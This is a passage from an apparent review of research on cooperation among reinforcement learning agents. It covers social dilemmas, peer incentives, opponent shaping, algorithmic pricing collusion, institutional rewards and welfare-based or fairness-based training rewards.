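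Kasberger and colleagues attribute the pattern to outdated estimates. If two learners begin at about the same time to cooperate after mutual defection, both get R, so they keep doing it. They may rarely test what happens when only one of them defects at that point, and their estimates for those situations can still date from when both always defected. When the researchers kept exploration at 5% or more in every round, the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

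More exploration during training had no consistent effect on cooperation. Increasing the expected number of random trials of each action in each situation from 20 to 1,000 raised cooperation from 55% to 85% with R = 40 and γ = 0.95. With the same R and γ = 0.90, the same increase lowered cooperation from 39% to about 20%. A higher learning rate could also cut cooperation in that treatment, from about 40% at 0.15 to about 20% at 0.25.

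Cooperation also depends on how learners are partnered. When Kasberger and colleagues repeatedly rematched learners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Training also took longer in these groups, so the change of partners may not fully explain the result, but the total payoff for each outcome of the game was the same as before.

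People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 treatments, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With the heavier exploration, however, the learners cooperated more than people in the two treatments with γ = 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, by 2 and 4 percentage points. People also used different strategies from the learners. In the four treatments with R of at least 40 and γ of at least 0.90, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. People hardly ever used either "shift" strategy. Some cooperated even with R = 32 and γ = 0.50, where selfish players cannot sustain cooperation, but the experiment does not show whether they cared about their partners or were still learning the game.

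### Changing the size of payoffs without changing their order

The condition T > R > P > S sets only the order of the payoffs, not their size. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* tests whether cooperation survives when all players' payoffs grow or shrink together during training. It focuses on peer incentives, in which learners change each other's rewards to make cooperation more attractive.

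One existing method, called MATE, has players exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, both players' rewards rise by two tokens if they cooperate together. If only one cooperates, it gains a token and the defector loses one. For cooperation to be at least as good as defection whatever the partner does, a token must be worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, a token worth 1 is just enough. Multiplying the game's payoffs by 10 without changing the token makes it far too small:

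| Player's reward including tokens | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 1 | −8 |
| Defects against a cooperator | −1 | −1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −2 | −29 |
| Defects against a defector | −2 | −20 |

Mutual cooperation still has the highest total payoff before tokens are counted, and its lead over the other outcomes is now ten times as large. A learner that followed this total would have no reason to stop cooperating, but one that follows its own reward, including tokens, now does better by defecting.

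The experiments covered this game and three larger ones, in which players collect coins or harvest apples. Four schedules changed the payoffs during training: a steady rise to five times their original size, a decay to about 2% of that original size, a jump to ten times with further steps up, and an irregular rise and fall. Each method had 20 runs per setting. MATE lost cooperation in every case except the steady rise in the apple-harvesting game. LIO, a method in which agents learn what incentives to give one another, maintained cooperation only in the four-player coin game.

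The token condition explains why larger payoffs disrupted cooperation, but not why smaller ones did. A token worth 1 is more than large enough when payoffs shrink, yet MATE still lost cooperation under the decay schedule. Cooperation evidently also depends on something about how these agents learn that isn't in the reward table.

The schedules did not affect ordinary selfish learners in the same experiments, because the algorithm normalized their returns to a standard average and spread before each update. The results therefore do not show that selfish learners in general respond to the size of payoffs.

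The paper's own method, DRIVE, avoids fixed incentives by having agents exchange the differences between their rewards. If one player keeps defecting against a cooperator, the exchange in effect swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets S and the cooperator gets T. Cooperating is then the better choice against both a cooperator (R > S) and a defector (T > P). Agents kept cooperating under the first three schedules. Under the fourth, cooperation had brief dips when payoffs came close to zero, but it recovered.

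DRIVE is designed to produce mutual cooperation, which does not always have the highest total payoff. In the earlier game with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, the swap would again make cooperation each player's better choice. Both would cooperate for a total of 6, although the total is 8 when only one player cooperates. The experiments used only games where mutual cooperation has the highest total, so they could not test a case like this.

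### Learners that anticipate how their partners learn

The learners described so far treat their partners as part of the environment. Learners that use opponent shaping instead try to influence what their partners learn. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended opponent shaping from two players to groups of three, four and five.

The two methods tested were LOLA and SHAPER. LOLA predicts a partner's next learning step and chooses its own update accordingly, which requires access to the partner's internal parameters. SHAPER does not need this access. It plays 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each against partners that update after every episode, and adjusts its own strategy only after all the episodes, based on its total reward. It can therefore learn to accept a loss early on if that changes its partners' later behaviour enough to increase its total reward.

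Both methods maximise only the shaping agent's own reward, but a single shaping agent often raised the group's total payoff above what ordinary learners achieved, because it steered the group away from outcomes that were bad for everyone, including itself. This advantage shrank as Souly and colleagues added players, and in the larger groups neither method reliably beat ordinary learning.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2. Each act of cooperation therefore raises the total by 3 in a group of three and by 7 in a group of five. Agents that followed the total would have more reason to cooperate in the larger group, although their own loss would be the same. The fading advantage fits self-interest better, but a larger group is also harder to influence, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

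A higher total did not benefit everyone equally. SHAPER exploited its partners in all the three-player games, most strongly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. In this Snowdrift game, the players who clear the road share a fixed cost and everyone benefits. The total is the same whether one player clears it or all do, so a group can get the highest total while one player does all the work. Adding shaping agents raised the total in Snowdrift, where they could leave the work to an ordinary learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shaping agents, and it fell when they became a majority and exploited the rest too heavily.

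Souly and colleagues also tested a tragedy of the commons in which the total payoff is higher when some players defect than when all cooperate. Every player gets 5 if enough of them cooperate, and each cooperator loses 3. In the three-player version two cooperators are enough, so the total is 9 with two and 6 with three. Two shaping agents and one ordinary learner coordinated, with one shaping agent cooperating and the other defecting. Self-interest is enough to sustain cooperation by two players, because if either one stops, its payoff falls from 2 to 0.

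## What happens when people or costs outside the game count towards welfare?

Sellers who learn to keep their prices high cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Suppose that two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each charges either 50 cents or 30 cents. All the buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. There are 1,000 potential buyers, and the most that each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $1, so 500 of them buy at 50 cents and 700 at 30 cents. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same demand rule in the simplest market they simulate. The sellers' profits, in dollars, form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging 50 cents:

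| Pricing game | C (50 cents) | D (30 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| C (50 cents) | 125, 125 | 0, 210 |
| D (30 cents) | 210, 0 | 105, 105 |

The sellers' combined profit is highest when both cooperate. An evaluator who also cares about the buyers can add their surplus, which is the difference between the most each buyer would pay and the price:

| Prices | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
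| Both charge 50 cents | $250 | $125 | $375 |
| At least one charges 30 cents | $210 | $245 | $455 |

When both prices rise from 30 to 50 cents, the 500 people who still buy pay the sellers $100 more, which doesn't change the total. The total falls by $80 because 200 other people stop buying a product that was worth 40 cents to them on average.

Counting other outsiders could reverse the ranking again. If each sale caused 60 cents of pollution damage, total welfare would be $75 at the higher price and $35 at the lower one. The pollution doesn't change the sellers' payoffs, so selfish learners would play the same way with or without it.

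Buyers influence such learners only by buying less. If both sellers charged 90 cents, only 100 people would buy, and the sellers would make just $90 between them. The remaining buyers' losses from paying more don't affect what the sellers learn.

### How Q-learners came to charge high prices

Most later work on this subject starts from an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learners each sell one product, which costs 1 per unit to make. The products differ a little, so a seller that raises its price loses its customers gradually. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

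exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing.

In this market, the competitive price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price, about 1.92, maximizes the sellers' combined profit. Each learner chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It remembered both prices from the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.95. Its choices were random at first and became less so over time. A session ended once neither learner had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, which took about 850,000 rounds with mid-range settings.

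Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% in all 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed tested, with 1,000 sessions for each.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the learners had failed to find anything better. They worked out each learner's best reply to the other's final strategy. With a learning rate of 0.15 and fairly extensive exploration, both learners were playing a best reply in about half the sessions, and on average a learner lost only 0.2% of its long-run profit by not playing one. The learned strategies also included punishment. If one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned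 to the earlier prices.

Patience and memory were both important. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding on the price grid alone could account for up to 12%. Learners with no memory also made only modest gains. These changes affect whether a price cut today will cost the seller anything later, while leaving profits and buyers' surplus the same at every pair of prices. The results therefore fit learners that follow their own long-run incentives.

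Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated the same market as the starting point for a study of advertising, and their Q-learners charged 1.70 on average. The demand formula gives the effect on each side of the market, compared with the competitive price:

| Price charged by both sellers | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
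|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 (Q-learners' average) | +36% | −29% | −4% |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | +51% | −54% | −14% |

At a price of 1.70, 87% of potential buyers still buy, compared with 94% at the competitive price, so most of what buyers lose goes to the sellers. The welfare loss would be small if every dollar counted equally, but large if buyers were given more weight.

### When collusion lowers prices

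Zhao and Berman then made the sellers compete for attention as well. Each seller on an online shopping site set a price and bid for the sponsored place at the top of the search results. Some buyers found searching too much trouble and considered only the sponsored product, while the rest considered both products. The winning seller paid for its buyers' clicks, at a rate set by its bid.

If both sellers raise their bids equally, each still wins half the time but pays more. Two sellers acting as one company would bid almost nothing and share the sponsored place, but competing sellers bid against each other and pass the cost on to buyers.

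Whether collusion raises or lowers prices depends on how many buyers look only at the sponsored product. As their share rises from none to all, the competitive price rises from 1.47 to about 2.1, because the sponsored place becomes more valuable and sellers bid more for it. The price that maximises the two sellers' combined profit falls from 1.92 to about 1.80, because buyers who see only one product and don't like it won't go on to buy the other. Zhao and Berman prove that full collusion leads to higher prices than competition when the share of these buyers is below a certain threshold, and to lower prices when it is above.

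The simulated Q-learners followed the same pattern. When few buyers looked only at the sponsored product, prices were above the competitive level. When enough buyers did, the learners bid less than competing sellers would, and their prices fell below the competitive level. Buyers' surplus and sellers' profits were then both higher than under competition. The site's owner, who is also outside the game, lost advertising income but could still gain overall from commission on the extra sales.

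In both kinds of market, the learners avoided moves that would raise their profit now and lower it later, such as undercutting or outbidding the other seller. Buyers lose when sellers stop undercutting each other and gain when they stop outbidding each other. Which effect is larger depends on the share of buyers who look only at the sponsored product. The learners' reward did not include buyers' surplus in either case, so neither the lower nor the higher prices are evidence of concern for buyers or hostility towards them.

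The proof compares full collusion with full competition, so it supports a claim about learning algorithms only if their prices fall between the two. The simulated learners' profits fell between the competitive and collusive levels. At the high end of the range, the learners gained 30% to 40% of the difference between those levels, compared with about 80% when advertising didn't matter.

Zhao and Berman also collected prices from Amazon for 2,382 popular search terms between April 2024 and April 2025. Markets with more algorithmic pricing had lower prices where they estimated that search was hard, and higher prices where it was easy. This agrees with the model, but it is a correlation. They also had to guess which sellers used algorithms, based on how closely each product's price followed the market average, and prices can move together for other reasons, such as a shared rise in costs.

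### Does collusion depend on the algorithm?

Other algorithms often behave more competitively in the same kinds of market. Deng and colleagues compared Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks, PPO and DQN, in three models of price competition. Q-learners tended to charge more than PPO and DQN, which generally ended up closer to the competitive price. When PPO or DQN competed against Q-learners that had already finished training, it soon earned more than they did. Mixing PPO and DQN in one market made high prices even less likely.

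Whether Q-learners collude also depends on the details of the algorithm and its training. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews several examples. Abada and colleagues found no collusion once Q-learners explored enough. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how the algorithm updated its estimates. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion learned in one environment broke down when they moved the algorithms to another.

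Exploration can also matter for a purely statistical reason. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, as if they had no competitors. In their example, apart from random noise, a seller's demand is

2.5 − 1 × own price + 0.4 × rival's price

Suppose both sellers' prices have always risen and fallen together. When a seller charges 1 more, its rival does too, so the seller loses only 0.6 in sales instead of 1. It concludes that demand is 2.5 − 0.6 × own price, so the price that maximises its revenue is 2.5/(2 × 0.6), or about 2.08. Two colluding sellers would choose the same price. If the rival's price has instead varied independently, the seller estimates the effect of its own price correctly, and both sellers end up at the competitive price of about 1.56.

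Random price experiments break the link between the two prices, but only if they continue on a large enough scale. Wu and Zeevi show three runs of the same market with the same algorithm, in which the sellers gradually experimented less, as is standard. One run ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. The incentives and total available profits were identical in all three, so neither explains the difference. When the sellers kept experimenting at a constant rate, prices settled at the competitive level.

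Wu and Zeevi also let each seller choose whether to include its rival's price in its estimates. A seller earned more by including it, whatever the other seller did, and prices became competitive when both included it. Sellers therefore have a reason to correct a mistake like leaving out the rival's price, whereas they have no such reason to lower a price kept high by the threat of punishment.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

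The most general negative result so far is in Nisan and Zerah (2026), *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. They call an action dominated at a given time if another action would have earned more in nearly every past round, given what the other players did. A domination-avoiding learner almost never plays dominated actions in the long run.

In the two-price game at the start of this section, charging 30 cents would have earned more than charging 50 cents in every round, so domination-avoiding sellers would abandon the higher price. With 15 prices, it takes more steps:

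1. The highest price earns less than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so both sellers stop using it.
2. Once it has gone, the next highest price is no longer worth charging against any price that the rival still uses, and the sellers abandon that too.
3. The same thing happens to the lowest prices, until only prices close to the competitive one remain.

Nisan and Zerah prove that in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues, two domination-avoiding learners spend almost all their time within two price steps of the competitive price. With the original settings, the competitive price is 1.47 and two steps are about 0.08.

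Many standard algorithms qualify, including fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to how often the rival has used each action, and multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. They still qualify if they keep separate records for each situation, such as each pair of prices in the previous round, so memory alone is not enough for collusion. Q-learning does not qualify because it adds the value of the next situation to the immediate payoff, so it can keep charging a high price that loses money now if a price cut would lead to lower profits later.

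Domination-avoiding learners compare only immediate payoffs, so the earlier invariance argument still holds for them when they have memory. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or not, they end up defecting almost all the time, whichever outcome has the highest total.

No-regret learning, a weaker and more common guarantee, does not rule out collusion. In the long run, a no-regret learner earns at least as much on average as it would have by always playing the best single action against the same moves by others. Nisan and Zerah show that such learners can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a simplified market where every buyer must buy from one of two sellers and the competitive price is 2. If both sellers charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the remaining 1%, always at the same time, each earns about 9.9 a round on average. Always charging 8 would have earned about 7, and always charging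 just under 1,000 would have earned about 9.8, so neither seller regrets its play. But charging 8 would have earned more than charging 10 in 99% of rounds, so a domination-avoiding learner would have stopped charging 10.

The simulations with familiar no-regret algorithms did reach competitive prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) suggests that a regulator might want to require algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome, since collusion law now focuses on explicit agreements. Such a rule would protect buyers in a market where sellers set only prices, but if it worked in a market like Zhao and Berman's, where most buyers look only at the sponsored product, buyers would pay more.

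### Evidence from faster algorithms and real markets

A serious objection to the original experiment was that learning took too long. At one round an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. It could reach stable high prices within 50,000 rounds, or just under six years at the same rate.

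The algorithm did not always punish price cuts effectively. In 36% of Frick's tests, the other seller's response made a one-round cut unprofitable. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a cut typically gained the seller only a few hundredths of a percent. These results show that neural networks do not always make pricing competitive, despite Deng and colleagues' findings for PPO and DQN.

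The best-known evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report that profit margins in areas with two competing stations rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. Margins also did not rise when only one of two competitors adopted it, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). This pattern suggests that the interaction between the two programs, and not just better forecasting by each, raised margins.

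*Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "now substantial", whereas Wu and Zeevi call empirical work on algorithmic collusion sparse. Both descriptions are reasonable, because researchers cannot tell how pricing software works just from seeing higher prices after firms adopt it. Companies rarely publish their pricing algorithms, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner find little evidence that Q-learning is commonly used. Most studies consider only two sellers. Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with more sellers, though still a substantial amount with three or four.

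### When cooperation costs more than it is worth

Cooperation that harms nobody can still lower welfare if someone has to pay for the incentives that encourage it. The evidence comes from population models in which players copy successful neighbours or choose according to a formula, not from reinforcement learners.

In the model by Han and colleagues, players meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. From time to time a player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population, and copies that member's strategy with probability

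1 / (1 + exp(β × (own payoff − other's payoff)))

A larger β makes players more likely to copy those who do better than them and less likely to copy those who do worse. Occasionally, a player switches to a random strategy instead.

A player who rewarded or punished another gave up 1 and changed the other's payoff by up to 5. More powerful punishments usually lowered the total payoff, while more powerful rewards generally raised it. Part of that difference is built into the model, because a punishment lowers both players' payoffs, whereas a reward that takes 1 from the giver and gives the other player 5 adds 4 to the total. Two players who cooperate and reward each other earn 5 each, but only 1 of that comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, so the higher total is not purely a benefit of cooperation.

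The comparison is easier to interpret when an outside institution pays for rewards that are worth less than they cost, as in the earlier example where each unit spent delivered only 0.7. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to the players' total before any reward, but its contribution net of the institution's spending falls as the reward grows:

| Reward a cooperator receives | Cost to the institution | Net contribution to welfare |
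|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.71 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 3.57 | −0.07 |

Welfare peaked at about 0.24 per person, with a reward of about 1.2 and a cooperation rate of roughly one half. With a reward of 2, welfare could not exceed 0.14 per person even if everyone cooperated.

Punishment by the institution produced as much cooperation as an equally effective reward, but it had to be much more efficient before welfare became positive, taking more than 2 from a defector for each unit the institution spent. At an efficiency of 3, welfare was highest with a penalty of about 1.6 and cooperation at about 80%. Each such penalty takes 1.6 from the defector and 0.53 from the institution, so it lowers the total by 2.13.

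A selfish reinforcement learner would similarly receive the institution's bonus for cooperating, but its reward would not account for the institution's spending. Measuring only how often such learners cooperate would therefore not show when larger bonuses begin to lower welfare. These papers don't test that prediction, and the most wasteful bonus could be very different for learners that value future rewards.

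### Where the best incentive lies

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, extended the question to players on a grid who interact with their neighbours. They compared rewards based on the whole population's behaviour with rewards based on local behaviour. They report that the spending per person that is best for welfare differs significantly from the spending that reaches a cooperation target most cheaply.

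The 2026 follow-up, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, makes it possible to see when this gap appears. Let b be the benefit that a cooperator gives, c its cost, θ the institution's spending on each cooperator, and a the payoff that each unit of spending delivers. When i players cooperate, welfare is

i × [b − c + (a − 1)θ]

If a is above 1, every unit spent adds more to the players' payoffs than it costs. Larger rewards then keep raising welfare even after almost everyone cooperates, because the payments themselves add to it. Maximizing welfare therefore requires far more spending than reaching a cooperation target.

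If a is below 1, each payment loses value, and the best policy depends on how strongly players respond to payoffs. When they respond weakly, the best reward can be zero, even though a positive reward would raise cooperation. When they respond strongly, the best reward is close to

[c + b/(N − 1)] / a

where N is the number of players. At this level of spending, cooperating and defecting pay the same. For N = 100, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, it is about 1.28. With a very strong response, β = 10, achieving 99% cooperation also takes spending of about 1.28, so here the two objectives nearly agree.

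However, this analysis adds up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. It leaves out the time when everyone cooperates, so it can favour rewards that keep the population mixed for longer. The 2024 model includes that time, so its finding that welfare can peak at half cooperation is more convincing.

The same measure strongly favours reward over punishment. In a population of 100, a reward gives higher welfare than an equally efficient punishment with the same effect on incentives whenever each unit spent changes a player's payoff by at least 0.09. The researchers had to make the benefit of cooperating 25 times its cost to find a case where some punishment was better than none.

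### Paying for incentives through taxes

In these models, the institution's money comes from outside the population. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, instead have a government tax the players to pay bonuses to cooperators. It correctly identifies whether a player cooperated with probability p, and each player has four interactions per round in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. If a fraction f of the population cooperates, the bonus needed to make cooperating pay as well as defecting is

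4(1 + f) / (2p − 1)

The bonus rises with cooperation because a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. When everyone cooperates, the bonus is 8 if the government always tells cooperators from defectors, 10 if it is right 90% of the time and 16 if it is right 75% of the time. Mistakes make the policy expensive because some defectors get the bonus and some cooperators don't.

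The tax takes the same share of everyone's income, so it doesn't change which action pays more. With perfect identification and no other costs, a bonus of 8 would require a tax rate of 40%, since each player's income when everyone cooperates is 12 from the game plus the bonus. The government also has to pay for identification and for repairing the damage that defectors cause. More accurate identification costs more but reduces the bonus needed. Vaccario and colleagues find that these costs make perfect cooperation impossible in their model, but the government can still keep cooperation high by adjusting accuracy as cooperation changes.

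Their government aims for as much cooperation as it can afford, not for maximum welfare. The two costs would have opposite effects on a welfare calculation. Spending on identification reduces the net benefit of inducing cooperation, as in the model by Han and colleagues. The cost of repairing damage falls as more people cooperate, so including it makes additional cooperation more valuable than it would be if only the players' payoffs counted.

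## Do learners follow a welfare objective when it is written into their reward?

If researchers apply a welfare measure only after training, it can't influence what agents learn. It becomes a training objective when they put it into the agents' reward. An agent trained on the total payoff still maximises its own reward, as a selfish learner does, but its incentives differ because that reward includes the other agents' payoffs.

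In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, subtracting 4 from a player's payoff whenever its partner cooperates doesn't change a selfish learner's single-round incentives, so it defects in both versions. If each player's reward is instead the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating in the original game raises that reward from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. After the subtraction, cooperating lowers it from 1 to −2 against a cooperator and from 2 to 1 against a defector. Learners trained on the sum would therefore switch from cooperating to defecting, as the outcome with the highest sum changes from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

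Learners whose reward includes a welfare objective have a direct incentive to follow it. But a group of them may not find the best outcome by that objective, and the outcome they find may not be good by other measures.

### Moral rewards in three games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they describe as the first systematic analysis of learners with rewards based on moral theories. They paired Q-learners that remembered the previous round and had each pair play 10,000 rounds, repeating this 100 times. One type of learner was selfish. The other five learned from these rewards:

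| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (gap between the two payoffs / total payoff) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus half of a kindness reward scaled down to at most 1 |

The three games were a Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), a Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken (R = 4, S = 2, T = 5, P = 1), and a Stag Hunt (R = 5, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2). Tennant and colleagues scored each pair by its total payoff, the equality of its two payoffs and the lower of the two.

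In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish learners always ended up defecting. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners always ended up cooperating, even with a partner that exploited them. The payoffs per round at the end of training were therefore:

| Pair | Payoffs | Total | Equality | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One selfish, one utilitarian | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
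| Two utilitarian learners | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Giving one of two selfish learners a utilitarian reward raised the total payoff but reduced equality and the lower of the two payoffs. The utilitarian learner's payoff fell from 2 to 1, while its partner's doubled. The total and the lower payoff both rose, with no loss of equality, only when both learners had a reward that led them to cooperate.

Selfish learners were less harmful partners in the other two games. Paired with one of the four cooperative types, they ended up cooperating in over 40% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% of runs of the Stag Hunt. But many were not yet choosing the action that earned them more. Against a partner that always cooperates, defection earns 5 instead of 4 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, while cooperation earns 5 instead of 4 in the Stag Hunt. These percentages might therefore change with longer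 training.

The equality learner had the poorest results of the five. Pairs of equality learners defected together in 50% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40% of the Volunteer's Dilemma and 48% of the Stag Hunt. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection gives a pair a combined payoff of 2 per round instead of 8, but each learner still gets the maximum reward of 1 because the payoffs are equal. Equality learners also exploited some of their cooperative partners, and had less equal payoffs than learners rewarded for cooperating. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, and report that equality learners gradually became fully cooperative in longer runs.

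These games can't show whether a learner is following the total in particular, because mutual cooperation is best by all three measures in every game. The kindness learner's reward doesn't depend on payoffs, yet it produced totals as high as the utilitarian learner's. The two should behave differently in the game with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0. Two kindness learners would still cooperate, for a total of 6, but two utilitarian learners would get a higher reward if one of them defected, which would raise the total to 8.

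### Replacing the sum with a product

When many agents share a reward equal to the total, they have no reason to prefer an equal division of it. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use an objective called proportional fairness instead. Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α × (sum of log Vⱼ over all other agents j)

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected long-run return and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the other agents. When α is 1, all agents maximise the same thing, the product of their returns, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. This is Nash welfare with a baseline of zero. A small gain to an agent counts in proportion to 1/V, so it matters ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20.

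Xu and colleagues prove that, in a two-player social dilemma where T exceeds R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches

log(T/R) / log(R/S)

In Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, this is about 0.26. If the players instead added α times the partner's payoff to their own, without logarithms, α would have to be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.5.

The outcome with the higher product can have the lower total. With R = 4, S = 1, T = 9 and P = 2, an unequal outcome has a total of 10 and a product of 9, while mutual cooperation has a total of 8 and a product of 16. If players settled on the same outcome every round, choosing the equal one would lower their total by 2 a round. But Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of long-run returns, so turn-taking, which gives each player an average of 5, has a product of 25. Learners with this objective would therefore have a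 reason to look for a pattern that gives equal returns and the highest total. Xu and colleagues don't test such a game because their definition of a social dilemma requires 2R > T + S.

The experiments use Clean Up, a simulated world where seven agents earn rewards by harvesting apples. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. With α set to 1, agents trained on the product eventually collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the sum. The product-trained agents shared the apples fairly evenly. In the sum-trained group, only two of the seven learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, was close to 0.8.

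The best policy for the sum gives a total at least as high as any other policy, so the sum-trained agents' total is low because they failed to find that policy, not because of what the sum rewards. Xu and colleagues suggest that a shared total makes it hard for an agent to tell which rewards its own actions produced, because it is also rewarded for apples that others would have collected anyway. Dividing each agent's contribution by its expected return reduces this problem.

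Giving others full weight wasn't best even with the product. Among the values of α that Xu and colleagues compared using the same algorithm, 0.7 gave the most apples, while 1 gave the fewest and the least equal division. Equality and the total improved together in this setting, but apples were plentiful enough that the agents had little to compete over. The researchers also acknowledge that the algorithm behind their main results differs from the one their theory supports.

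*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* offers a clearer view of the trade-off. Its learning rule combines an agent's own return x with its partner's return y:

[w × xᵖ + (1 − w) × yᵖ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is a weighted sum. Lower values of p penalise inequality more. Like the rule that McAvoy and colleagues used to lead selfish partners into turn-taking, it rewards both a high total and an equal division. The experiments used two agents in Clean Up, with a cleaning tool that failed half the time, and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many of them. Equality runs from 0 to 1:

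| Training reward | Clean Up: total per step | Clean Up: equality | Harvest: total per step | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Average of both payoffs | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own payoff with a penalty for inequality | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Combined rule | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Moving from selfish rewards to the average raised the total and lowered equality in both games. In all ten Clean Up runs with the average, one agent cleaned and the other collected nearly all the apples. The combined rule led both agents to clean in nine of its ten runs, and raised both the total and equality compared with the average. The researchers tuned the rule's two settings separately for each game. The Clean Up results are stronger evidence than the Harvest results because the Harvest comparison used only one random seed.

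### Fairness between unequal agents

Comparing payoffs directly can backfire when some agents earn more for doing the same thing. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma where payoffs are years in prison and the second player has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Their correction puts each player's payoff on a scale from its own worst result to its own best:

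| Outcome | Payoffs | Gap | Rescaled payoffs | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0 |
| Only the second defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the first defects | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |

The players' actual payoffs are closest when the second player exploits a cooperator, so a penalty for inequality gives that player an extra reason to defect. After rescaling, the penalty applies when either player exploits the other.

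Inequity aversion, one of the two existing methods that Demir and colleagues modify, gives an agent this reward:

own reward − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which it is ahead)

The comparisons use a running total of recent rewards, e. The modified version replaces this with

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

It also lets researchers set stronger penalties for agents with more influence on the environment. Agents share information about rewards only with others they can see.

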